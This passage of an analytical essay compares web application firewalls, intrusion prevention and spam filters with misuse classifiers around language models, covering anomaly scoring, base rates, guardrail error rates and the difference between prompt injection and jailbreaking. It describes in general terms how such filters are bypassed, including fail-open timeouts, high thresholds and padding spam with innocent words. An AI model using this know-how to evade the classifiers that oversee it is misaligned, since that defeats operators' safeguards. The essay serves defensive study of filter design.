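# Web application firewalls, intrusion prevention and spam filters as precedents for AI misuse classifiers

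## What a perimeter filter does, and its counterpart in AI

A perimeter filter inspects traffic entering or leaving the system it protects and can block that traffic without changing the system. Organisations have relied on such filters since the early 1990s, largely because they run software that they cannot fully trust and often cannot fix quickly. An intrusion prevention system (IPS) watches network traffic for attacks and blocks them. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests to a website and the website's responses. A spam filter sorts incoming mail.

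Companies that build or deploy large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now put similar filters around them. A misuse classifier is a model, separate from the language model or attached to it, that judges prompts or outputs and can stop harmful ones without changing the language model. Developers also use safety training, which is further training that changes the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it declines harmful requests. Security engineers have long argued over a similar choice between filtering attacks at the edge of a website and repairing its code.

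### A web request and an email

Suppose a customer of an online bookshop types the name O'Reilly into the search box. The browser puts the name in a request in HTTP, the format that browsers and web servers share, then encrypts and sends it. The request usually reaches a network firewall first. *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (Radack, 2009), a bulletin of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes firewalls by how much of the traffic they can interpret. The oldest kind, the packet filter, checks where each packet of data comes from and where it is going, but ignores its content. A stateful firewall also keeps a table of open connections and drops packets that do not fit them. An application firewall can interpret the protocol in use, so it can stop an email with a forbidden type of attachment. A proxy gateway prevents the two machines from connecting directly by holding one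 connection with the client and another with the server. A basic firewall would let the bookshop search through, because it comes from an ordinary address and goes to a port that the shop keeps open for everybody.

An IPS often stands close to that firewall. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) defines an intrusion detection system (IDS) as software that automates the search for signs of attack, and an IPS as software with the same capabilities that can also try to stop the attack. Many of these systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns written to match known attacks. The customer's search is encrypted, however, so the IPS cannot compare its contents with signatures unless some device has already decrypted it. Ivan Ristić, who wrote the open-source WAF ModSecurity, told Biancuzzi in *ModSecurity 2.0 hits the streets* that he decided against building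 on Snort, a popular intrusion detection program, partly because it worked at the lower network layers and could not inspect encrypted traffic.

The WAF sits directly in front of the web server, or runs inside it, where the request is readable. It can examine the page address, form fields and cookies, and later the response. If no rule matches, the application receives the name, builds a query and passes it to the database, which returns a list of books.

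That last step is where SQL injection, the textbook attack on websites, happens. Applications use the language SQL to give commands to databases, and SQL uses quotation marks to show where a piece of text starts and stops. A carelessly written application builds its command by pasting the visitor's text between two such marks. The apostrophe in O'Reilly is the same character as the closing mark, so the database treats the text as ending after the O and tries to read the rest of the name as part of the command. An honest customer just gets an error message, but an attacker can choose what follows the apostrophe so that it forms a valid command, and the database may then reveal or delete other people's records. MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the fault as the database interpreting a user's input as instructions instead of ordinary data.

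A rule that blocks every apostrophe also blocks a harmless search for O'Reilly, which is a false positive. A laxer rule may let a harmful input through, which is a false negative. MITRE recommends fixing the application instead, using parameterised queries. The application sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. MITRE rates an application firewall as "Moderate" in effectiveness, useful where a third party controls the code, as an emergency measure during the repair, or as an extra layer. It also warns of bypasses, which are inputs that pass the filter and still do harm in the system behind it. The strongest argument for a filter is a case MITRE records from 2008, when a single attack string compromised a large number of web servers running many different programs. One good signature could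 have protected all of them.

Email filtering works similarly. When the sender's mail server contacts the recipient's, the filter may refuse the connection if the sending address has a bad history. Otherwise it examines the message's headers, wording, links and attachments, combines the findings into a score, and delivers the message, puts it in a junk folder or rejects it. The junk folder lets the recipient recover a false positive, an option a blocked web visitor rarely has. The weak point behind a spam filter is often a person. No software update makes people immune to plausible fraud, so mail operators have no fix that would let them retire the filter.

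### The older filters since 1991

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, made its first major sale of an application-layer firewall in June 1991, to the chemicals company DuPont. The firewall grew out of work by Marcus Ranum and others on filters that could interpret the content of a program's traffic as well as its destination. Ranum and two colleagues at another company released a free toolkit for such firewalls in 1993, and a commercial descendant called Gauntlet followed. Because filters are software, they can have security flaws of their own. In May 2000, the security researcher Jim Stickley found one in Gauntlet that let an outsider reach the underlying operating system and bypass the firewall's controls.

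Filters made for websites came later. In 1999, Perfecto Technologies, soon renamed Sanctum, released AppShield, an early WAF that derived its policy from the pages a site sent to visitors. According to a 2002 press report, 60 of the Fortune 100 companies had used it.

ModSecurity, which Ristić released in November 2002, made the technique available to people without a corporate budget. He told Biancuzzi that few people then worried about web application security, and that educating them would take too long. He also knew as a programmer that secure code is hard to write under deadline, even for those who understand the problem. So he wanted something in front of the application to screen incoming requests. He built it as a module for the Apache web server because not everybody could afford a separate machine, let alone a second one in case the first failed. One use he singled out was "just-in-time"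 patching, a temporary fix outside the vulnerable application. Engineers now call this a virtual patch, a filter rule that blocks attacks on a known flaw while the flaw remains.

A WAF engine does little without rules. Most ModSecurity installations use the free Core Rule Set, maintained by the non-profit Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP). These rules target general classes of attack rather than one site's particular flaws. Cloud WAFs later moved the filter off the customer's premises. The site's owner routes all traffic through the data centres of a provider such as Cloudflare, which runs the filter there and can write a rule once and apply it for every customer.

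### A prompt

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot how to make a dangerous substance. An input classifier may check the prompt first. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, by Radwan and Deschamps, describes one that Cloudflare sells. The filter must first locate the prompt within the request, because each LLM provider formats requests differently. If it does not recognise the format, it checks the whole request. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) acknowledges that this can cause false positives, for instance when a customer's name in another field triggers the check for personal data.

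Llama Guard 3, an openly available language model tuned to classify content, labels content as safe or unsafe and returns one of 13 default categories, such as violence or self-harm. The site's owner then writes an ordinary WAF rule that logs or blocks chosen categories. Radwan and Deschamps had considered lists of forbidden words but found them insufficient, since users get round them easily and the lists don't account for context. They also note that Llama Guard has a fixed knowledge cutoff, which is a limitation for topics like elections.

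Cloudflare runs several checks in parallel, each with a hard limit of two seconds. When time runs out, the system goes ahead with whatever checks have finished. If the topic check is slow, the prompt would presumably get no topic verdict, and a rule against unsafe topics would have nothing to act on. WAF engineers call a filter fail-open if all traffic passes when it breaks, and fail-closed if none does. Cloudflare's time limit leans towards fail-open, to keep the customer's service fast. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues, 2026) recommends leaning towards fail-closed, with stricter policies or human review when detectors degrade.

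A prompt that passes the classifier reaches the safety-trained model. Developers typically train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with the answers they want, or by rewarding such answers in further training. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across the model's weights, not written in a line of code. A business that rents access to the model can quickly put a classifier in front of it but usually cannot redo its safety training.

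An output classifier checks the answer, either once it is complete or while the model is still producing it. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues describe a filter of the second kind, which would accumulate signals from the text as it streams out and could black out a passage, substitute a safe reply or cut the answer off. Output checks have an advantage against misuse because usable instructions in an answer give the classifier something to recognise even if the request looked innocent. Yet Cloudflare's commercial product has mostly checked inputs. Its WAF could already scan responses for card numbers and secret keys, but Radwan and Deschamps list wider control over responses as a plan, and the 2026 announcement describes detection on prompts only.

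### Misuse and prompt injection

People often confuse two threats to language models, misuse and prompt injection, and the comparison with web security fits each differently. In misuse, the user wants harmful help from the model, and the victim is usually somebody outside the conversation. In prompt injection, a third party plants text that the model reads while working, and that text makes the model act against the user or the business that runs it. The standard example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to sway an automated screening tool.

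Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about LLMs, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model itself, whereas prompt injection requires an application that joins its developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text (definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). He named prompt injection after SQL injection, where an application also joins a trusted command to untrusted text.

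The analogy with SQL injection describes the fault well but is a poor guide to the remedy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and other text in a prompt. A database can keep the two apart, which makes parameterised queries possible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, he warned that defenders may never fully mitigate prompt injection and should concentrate on limiting the damage.

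Misuse resembles SQL injection even less, though none of these papers makes this point. A user who asks how to do something dangerous does not have to break out of a data field, because the prompt is meant for instructions. The model does not have to malfunction as the bookshop's application does, because answering questions is its normal function. The filter must therefore judge what the user wants and what the answer would enable, and in this respect it is closer to a spam filter than to a WAF.

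The table's pairing of safety training with repairing an application is an inference. Molteni makes a similar point in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, where he writes that some LLM vulnerabilities, like some web vulnerabilities, are best addressed in design, development and training. But his examples include poisoned training data and excessive permissions, and he does not discuss teaching a model to refuse.

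| Setting | Attacker | Request | Protected system | Filter | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | A remote machine or its operator | Network packets | Server software | IPS | Software update |
| Website | A visitor | HTTP request | Application and database | WAF | Corrected code, such as parameterised queries |
| Email | A spammer or fraudster | Message | Mailbox and reader | Spam filter | None that is complete; readers can learn caution |
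| LLM, misuse | The user | Prompt or conversation | The model, and outsiders whom its answer could harm | Input and output classifiers | Safety training |
| LLM, prompt injection | A third party | Document, web page or tool result that the model reads | The application and its user | Classifier on incoming text | None that is complete; tighter limits on what the model may do |

### Vendors and the WAF comparison

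Cloudflare made the comparison early, when it announced a commercial product called Firewall for AI on 4 March 2024. Molteni presented it as a WAF for applications that use LLMs, but acknowledged limits to the likeness (Cloudflare, 2024). A bank's website offers a fixed set of operations, such as checking a balance or making a transfer, and the bank can secure it by controlling those. An LLM takes free text and may answer the same prompt differently each time, so nobody can list its operations in advance. A conventional application also keeps its code separate from its data, whereas training mixes the data into the model. Molteni still proposed a familiar WAF mechanism, which gives each prompt a score from 1 to 99, with 1 the most likely to be an injection. Customers could combine this score with other signals in their blocking rules.

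Cloudflare first opened a public test version that found LLM applications on a customer's site and detected personal data (Cloudflare, 2025), and added the Llama Guard check later. In March 2026 it put AI Security for Apps on general release. This is apparently the same product under a new name, since the brief for Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* links to the old Firewall for AI address. Cloudflare promotes the product on the main strength of a cloud WAF, which is its view of traffic across many sites. Cloudflare estimates that its network handles traffic for roughly 20% of the web, so it can hope to spot an attack on one site before it reaches another.

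Molteni blurs the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking, which is useful to know when reading vendors' claims. He defines prompt injection as manipulating a model through specially crafted inputs, which is broad enough to include jailbreaking, and classes it as "model abuse" alongside requests that are merely off-topic. Filter vendors have little reason to separate the two threats because the same filter inspects for both, but buyers should care about the difference because each threat needs a different fix.

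Vendrell Farreny and colleagues make the fullest version of the comparison. They propose a "Generative Application Firewall" that would bring scattered protections under one point of control, as a WAF does for web traffic. The design has five layers: rate limits and address blocking, user permissions, checks on the form of inputs, checks on the meaning of single prompts, and checks on a whole conversation, which they consider the hardest part. Like Ristić, they argue that perfectly secure applications would not need such a filter, but that developers rush and often lack the expertise. All seven authors work at NeuralTrust, which sells an AI gateway, a product that sits between applications and LLM providers. Eight outside experts endorse the paper as individuals.

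The paper contains no test results, so it is evidence of how a vendor sees the problem and not of how well such a filter works. It does propose a measure of the delay a filter adds,

$$\Delta = p95(t_{\text{with GAF}}) - p95(t_{\text{baseline}}),$$

where p95 is the time within which 95% of requests finish the step and *t* runs from the submission of the prompt until the model begins its output. A slow output check could do well on this measure, because any delay after the first word does not count.

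Vendrell Farreny and colleagues overstate some of the contrasts with WAFs when they write that WAFs judge each request in isolation and can only allow or block it. In 2006, ModSecurity 2.0 could already track addresses, sessions and users across requests and add up suspicious events over time, as Ristić explained to Biancuzzi. ModSecurity can also redirect a request or run a script in response. The paper's point about language is stronger, because a WAF signature matches the form of an input, and a harmful prompt can be an ordinary, well-formed sentence.

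## How rules score a request, and what false alarms cost

Each rule in ModSecurity's Core Rule Set (CRS) that matches a request adds points to a running total, and ModSecurity blocks the request if the total reaches a threshold. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) lists Google Cloud Armor, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare among the commercial WAFs that have adopted the CRS.

### From request to verdict

Suppose the bookshop's customer searches for O'Reilly again. ModSecurity first splits the request into its address, headers and form fields, so that each rule can target a specific part. It then transforms that part as the rule directs, for instance by decoding characters that the browser encoded or by changing capitals to lowercase. This is called normalisation, and it puts the input into a standard form before the rule is applied. Without it, an attacker could evade some patterns by changing a few capitals.

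ModSecurity then checks the request against the CRS rules, which are mostly regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, part of the project's documentation, gives a sample rule that matches if the Content-Length header, which gives the size of a request's body, contains anything except digits. The rule's severity is "critical", so a match adds five points to the request's score. An "error" adds four, a "warning" three and a "notice" two, and these values are unchanged in version 4 of the rules. ModSecurity typically logs the rule's number and the text that matched, but the rule itself does not block the request.

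After all the request rules have run, ModSecurity compares the request's total score with the inbound threshold, which is 5 by default. It blocks the request if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise passes it to the application. The response then goes through its own rules, with a separate score and a default threshold of 4. By then the application has already carried out the request, so the filter can only withhold the response. Similarly, an output classifier on a language model can keep harmful text from the user but can't undo an action the model has already taken through a connected tool.

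An optional setting lets ModSecurity block a request as soon as its headers score high enough, without checking the body. This saves work and keeps the server from handling a hostile body. However, the log is less complete because the rules for the body never run. After an operator corrects a false alarm in the headers, the same request may trigger another in the body.

In the older, "traditional" mode, a matching rule could block the request immediately. In a post published by LevelBlue, a security company, the rule writers explain that they separated detection from the response because they were writing for sites they had never seen and wanted to find problems without "telling the user how to react to them". Cloudflare's AI filter similarly separates Llama Guard's label from the customer's own rule.

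### How the threshold changes the result

Suppose a request triggers one warning and one notice. Neither would block it alone, but together they score 5 and ModSecurity denies the request. If the operator raises the threshold to 7, the request passes, and so does any attack that matches just one critical rule, however dangerous the attack is.

| Request | Matches | Score | Threshold 5 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 40 |
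|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak signs | One warning, one notice | 5 | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Rare protocol attack | One critical | 5 | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| One strong sign and one weak | One critical, one notice | 7 | Block | Block | Pass | Pass |
| SQL injection | Four critical | 20 | Block | Block | Block | Pass |

The last column is realistic. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 60, 40 and 25 for its version of the rules, with 40 as the default. At the usual five points per critical match, a request needs eight such matches to reach 40. OWASP CRS names Cloudflare as a vendor whose default is far too high, and says the setting "will result in bypasses". Cloudflare has a practical reason for caution, since it warns that its strictest setting may block ordinary file uploads. It can also protect customers with rules outside this scoring system, which might stop an attack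 that scores 20 here.

The OWASP project objects because the rules cover attacks unevenly. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real SQL injection attack can easily score 15 or 20. A rare protocol attack may have only one rule and can never score more than 5. The total is a poor measure of danger because it depends partly on how much attention the rule writers have given to a type of attack. The project therefore advises operators to leave the threshold at 5 and control strictness by choosing which rules to run.

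### Paranoia levels

Operators make that choice with a setting called the paranoia level, which runs from 1 to 4. Each level adds rules to those of the level below. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* recommends level 1 for everybody with a web server and level 2 for sites that handle real user data, such as an ordinary online shop. It recommends level 3 for online banking and level 4 for an organisation's "crown jewels".

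User complaints helped shape these levels. Some rules now in level 2 ran by default in version 2 of the rule set, but OWASP CRS removed them from the default in version 3 because they so often caused false positives. The rules still help against disguised attacks, so a site on the default setting now has less protection but angers fewer customers.

In *ModSec-Learn*, Scano, Floris and colleagues (2024) measured how the extra rules affect accuracy. They drew 25,000 harmless samples from a large public collection of real-world traffic, and 25,000 SQL injection samples from public datasets and a testing tool set to disguise its attacks. They kept 10,000 of these samples for the test. With only ModSecurity's SQL injection rules turned on, they tried every threshold at each paranoia level and recorded how many attacks it caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs.

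| Paranoia level | SQL injection rules enabled | Attacks caught with standard points | Attacks caught with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 92.50% | 92.50% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.45% | 99.34% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.55% | 99.35% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.55% | 99.35% |

Stricter levels catch fewer attacks when the operator keeps false positives down to 1%. Their extra rules add points to harmless requests as well as attacks, so the operator has to raise the threshold, and some attacks then score below it. If the threshold stayed at 5, level 4 would catch everything that level 1 catches, because extra rules can only add points.

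The last column shows the results after Scano and colleagues replaced the hand-assigned points with weights that a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had learned from the other 40,000 samples. Spam filters have long learned their scores in much the same way. The extra rules contained useful information that the standard points had not used. Some rules received negative weights because harmless traffic triggered them more than attacks did, and the model could leave out 18 rules without losing accuracy.

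Scano and colleagues say their method improves detection by more than 45%. That is a relative gain at level 4, where detection rose from 68.55% to 99.45% with their best model. At level 1, the default, the method made no difference. Their models were also trained on the same collections that supplied the test data, whereas CRS's developers had to write rules for sites in general. I would therefore be cautious about expecting 99% detection on a live site.

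*Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026) reports a lower detection rate, 87.9%, for ModSecurity at level 1, the default. The researchers ran Burp, a commercial scanner, against a practice website with deliberate flaws, and ModSecurity missed 109 of 901 SQL injection inputs. The test covered only malicious inputs, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also did not measure how many of the 109 missed inputs would have done damage.

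### WAFs that only watch

A WAF in monitor-only mode scores and logs requests but never blocks them. Operators generally intend this mode to be temporary. They read the log, find the harmless requests that scored too high, and write exclusions, which switch off a rule for a particular page or form field. The OWASP CRS project estimates that this tuning could take many weeks at level 4. It also warns that operators who skip the tuning may annoy so many users that the organisation turns the rules off completely.

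Operators can also phase in blocking. Christian Folini, who wrote a popular tutorial on the subject, recommends turning it on at once with a very high threshold, even 10,000, and lowering the threshold as the false positives disappear. An operator who wants to move from level 1 to level 2 can also run the new rules without counting their points towards a block. This technique doesn't depend on web traffic, so AI developers could test a stricter classifier in the same way, by recording what it would have refused before letting it refuse anything. The CRS documentation doesn't make this comparison.

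The evidence on how many WAFs stay in monitor-only mode comes from surveys, all paid for by security vendors. *The State of Web Application Firewalls*, Ponemon's survey of 595 practitioners for Cequence Security, found that only 22% of WAFs "both detect and block attacks". That figure probably understates how many blocked attacks. Data Center Knowledge gives the full breakdown as 43% for alerts, 35% for detection and blocking, and 22% for both. These shares add up to 100%, so most likely 43% blocked nothing and the other 57% blocked something. Help Net Security's *Organizations dissatisfied with WAFs ineffective protection, time-consuming management, high cost* (2019) also describes the 43% as using their WAFs only to generate alerts.

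In the same survey, staff spent an average of 45 hours a week responding to alerts and another 16 writing or updating rules. Organisations paid about $419,000 for WAF products and services, and about $200,000 more for people to manage them.

*Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security* (Grady and DeMattia, 2021), a survey commissioned by the WAF vendor Fastly, asked 500 organisations what they had done about false positives in the previous year. Some 53% had switched tools to logging or monitoring, 12% had turned tools off, and 26% had done both. These answers suggest that false positives often lead operators to give up protection they have already bought. They don't show that 79% of WAFs were only logging or monitoring, because they cover several kinds of security tool and an organisation could give them after changing just one.

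The most recent survey, from January 2026, has more than 900 respondents. Cloud Security Alliance's *Proof is the Application Security Bottleneck* (2026) reports that only 17% configure their WAFs to block attacks on applications automatically. The remaining 83% include organisations that block well-understood patterns and send alerts about the rest, so this figure doesn't show how many use monitor-only mode either. Respondents' main complaint was that a WAF knows too little about the application to block safely, followed by fear of disrupting the business. Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026) says the survey was sponsored by Miggo Security, which sells a way of blocking attacks inside the running application. The main complaint suits Miggo's commercial interest, though it agrees with what the CRS project tells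 its users.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. People tend to forget the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, when they judge a test. The classic treatment in computer security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which works out the consequences for intrusion detection systems.

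Let *I* stand for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm. An operator wants to know P(*I*|*A*), the probability that there is an intrusion given that the alarm has gone off. A laboratory test gives something else, P(*A*|*I*), the probability of an alarm given an intrusion. There are two ways to write the probability that both happen:

$$P(A)\,P(I\mid A) = P(I)\,P(A\mid I).$$

An alarm can come from an intrusion or from harmless activity, so P(*A*) is the sum of those two cases. Dividing by it gives Bayes' rule:

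$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}.$$

The symbol ¬*I* means no intrusion, so P(*A*|¬*I*) is the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, P(¬*I*) is almost 1, so the false-positive rate dominates the result and the detection rate hardly matters.

Take a website that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. It raises 9.5 true alarms on average and about 500 false ones:

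$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{9.5}{9.5+500}\approx 1.9\%.$$

Perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless requests.

Axelsson reached a similar requirement by imagining a network of a few dozen computers with two intrusions a day. It would produce a million log records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events. If the IDS caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that people would stop paying attention to them. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) had already doubted that even a system built on known attack patterns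 could achieve a rate of one in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

His numbers were assumptions, as he acknowledged, and he had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Grady and DeMattia's survey fits this fairly well. Respondents received an average of 53 alerts a day from their web security tools and judged 45% of them false, and most had taken some tools out of blocking mode.

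That 45% is far lower than the 98% in the worked example. One likely reason is that automated scanners constantly probe public websites, so the base rate is much higher than 10 in a million. Respondents may also have counted every hostile probe as a true alarm, even if it could never have succeeded. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm figure should therefore say what traffic the filter checked and what counted as an attack.

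Blocking can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. In the worked example, the filter refuses about 53 harmless requests for each attack it stops, so blocking is worthwhile if the average attack would do more harm than 53 wrongful refusals. A shop might reasonably accept that ratio to protect its customer database, but not to keep rude words out of its product reviews.

### The same trade-off in AI classifiers

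A misuse classifier also has a threshold, which its developer sets by choosing a number or by wording the instructions more or less strictly. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. Axelsson's calculation for computer networks applies just as well to prompts, since most users of a general chatbot presumably have no harmful purpose.

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested 22 classifier set-ups on five collections of harmless prompts and five of attacks. The set-ups included small dedicated classifiers, commercial services, and general language models instructed to act as judges. The harmless collections included PHTest, whose prompts merely look harmful, and the attack collections included WildJailbreak, whose prompts try to get round a model's safety training.

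They report F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1. These are hard to translate into refused users. If a collection contains only one kind of prompt, however, the share *r* that the classifier labels correctly follows from the score:

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

The percentages below come from applying this formula to the published scores, on the assumption that PHTest is entirely harmless and WildJailbreak entirely harmful.

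| Classifier | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, short instructions | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 7% | 17% |
| Mistral Large, short instructions | 9% | 36% |
| Mistral Large, detailed instructions | 21% | 13% |
| Guardrails AI | 15% | 55% |
| Enkrypt AI | 15% | 27% |

The two general language models show the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms most clearly. With more detailed instructions, Mistral Large missed far fewer attacks but wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts. The same change gave GPT-4o a better trade-off. Azure's service flagged no harmless prompts, largely because it flagged very little in most of the tests.

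Kumar and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that better security always reduces usefulness or speed. Enkrypt AI's service scored higher than Guardrails AI's on all ten collections and was also faster, so a customer who switched would have gained on every measure. Adjusting a single classifier does involve a trade-off, but a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. All five authors work for Enkrypt AI, which is a reason to want an independent test before accepting the ranking. The language models they used as judges are well behind those of 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date.

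PHTest is deliberately difficult, so its error rates would be far too high for everyday prompts. But the tested version of Llama Guard also wrongly flagged about 1% (by the same conversion) of No Robots, a collection of ordinary prompts, and it missed 53% of the attacks in WildJailbreak. With 10 such attacks in a million ordinary prompts, it would raise nearly 10,000 false alarms and fewer than five true ones.

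False positives also affect some users more than others. Kumar and colleagues drew some of their harmless test prompts from healthcare, law and politics, where legitimate questions often share words with harmful ones, and they describe the problem as underexplored. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 500 prompts in a million, all from the 1% that are about medicine or computer security. If the developer publishes only the overall rate of 0.05%, readers won't see that professionals asking about those subjects have 5% of their prompts refused.

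A different threshold may not help these users much. A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its own systems, may type exactly the same request as a criminal. The difference is who is asking and whether they have permission, which the prompt alone can't establish. WAF operators report a similar problem when they say that the filter lacks information about the application, though the Cloud Security Alliance doesn't draw this parallel.

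### Responding to an alarm without refusing

Web filters can respond to an alarm without blocking the request, and most of these responses have a plausible counterpart in AI. In Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, a request's score triggers a "managed challenge", a test the visitor must pass to continue. An AI developer could similarly ask a user to verify their identity or profession before the model answers. This would help the penetration tester more than any change to the threshold, though users would lose some privacy and convenience.

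Another option is to run a second, more careful check on the prompts that raise an alarm. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Enkrypt AI's service took about 0.05 seconds per attack prompt, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning took 8.6 seconds. At the slower speed, checking a million prompts would take 99 days of processing, but checking only the 510 that raised an alarm in the worked example would take 73 minutes. If the second check confirmed 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about nine real alarms and 25 false ones would remain, so more than a quarter would now be real. But the system would miss about one attack in ten instead of one in twenty. The second check would also remove fewer false alarms if it made the same mistakes as the first, which is likely when an innocent prompt resembles a harmful one.

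People can also review alarms, but at five minutes each, the 510 alarms from every million prompts would take one reviewer more than 42 hours, about a full working week. Review after the fact also can't stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user. It seems better suited to deciding whether to suspend an account, or to checking a small number of alarms in the most serious categories.

A developer can also wait for more evidence about a user before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes an intrusion detection system useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. The CRS project describes a related idea, in which a visitor who triggers one rule faces a higher paranoia level from then on.

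By Bayes' rule, a second alarm can be very informative. Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious and the classifier has the error rates from the worked example. After one alarm, the chance that the user is malicious is 1.9%. After a second, it is 97%, if false alarms strike harmless users at random. But a virologist who triggers the classifier on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday, because her work hasn't changed. A developer who treated her alarms as independent evidence would become almost certain that she was malicious. Waiting for a second alarm is also a poor policy where a single answer could do great harm.

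Finally, the system can send the prompt to another model, such as a less capable one or one with stricter safety training. A harmless user then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes each false positive less harmful, so the developer can set a lower threshold. How well this protects against malicious users depends on what information the substitute can give them, so the developer would have to test it on the same harmful requests the classifier is meant to catch.

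## Spam filters and senders who adapt

The Core Rule Set's developers decide how many points each rule adds. In the early 2000s, programmers began to build spam filters that calculate points from mail that users have already sorted. These filters are the closest technical precedent for misuse classifiers, because developers train both on examples and both have to classify text by its meaning. The main papers on spam date from 2002 to 2006 and don't discuss chatbots, so the comparisons with AI are inferences.

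### Learning from sorted mail

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) explained how to build a statistical spam filter with a few lines of code. Graham, a programmer, had spent about six months writing rules by hand. They worked well at first. Looking only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few per cent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he credited two conference papers from 1998 with trying statistics before he did.

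His filter starts with about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and counts how often each word occurs in each collection. If a word occurs *b* times in *N<sub>b</sub>* spam messages and *g* times in *N<sub>g</sub>* legitimate ones, its spam probability is

$$p=\frac{b/N_b}{b/N_b+2g/N_g}.$$

Graham doubled each word's count in legitimate mail to reduce false positives. A word that occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate ones gets a spam probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0025), or about 0.95. The filter keeps every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so no word counts as proof, and it assigns 0.4 to a word that appears in neither collection.

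When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$P=\frac{\prod p_i}{\prod p_i+\prod(1-p_i)}.$$

It treats the message as spam if *P* is above 0.9. Suppose a short message contains only three informative words, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20. The product of these is 0.1881, and the product of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.80 is 0.0004, so

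$$P=\frac{0.1881}{0.1881+0.0004}\approx 0.998.$$

The third word points towards innocence, but the other two outweigh it and the filter blocks the message.

The formula assumes that half of all mail is spam, which is roughly right. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found in its own monitoring that spam made up 44.99% of global email in 2025. Spam filters therefore avoid most of the false alarms that a low base rate causes in intrusion detection.

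Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives. He trained and tested the filter on his own mail, and he doesn't say how many messages he tested. Even if the test included 4,000 legitimate messages, zero false positives would be consistent with a true false-positive rate as high as one in 1,300.

Graham objected to filters that add up points, such as SpamAssassin, because nobody knows what a score means. The same objection applies to the Core Rule Set (CRS). But his own probabilities are less meaningful than he suggests. His formula treats each word as independent evidence, although words tend to occur in groups, as in "Dear Sir or Madam". Counting related words separately makes the filter overconfident, which may be why Graham found that few messages had probabilities near the middle of the range.

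Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter. His legitimate mail often mentioned Lisp, a programming language, and his spam never did, so the word acted as "a kind of password". Spammers would struggle to guess a different set of passwords for each recipient. Still, one spam got through because it happened to mention several programming languages and the name of a friend.

### Adding good words

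A spammer can produce the same accident deliberately. Suppose the sender of the three-word message adds three innocent words with probabilities of 0.01 each:

$$P=\frac{0.1881\times 0.01^3}{0.1881\times 0.01^3+0.0004\times 0.99^3}\approx 0.0005.$$

The sales pitch is unchanged, but the filter now rates the message as almost certainly legitimate. Even one such word would have been enough, because it lowers *P* to 0.83. Taking logarithms shows why these words are so powerful:

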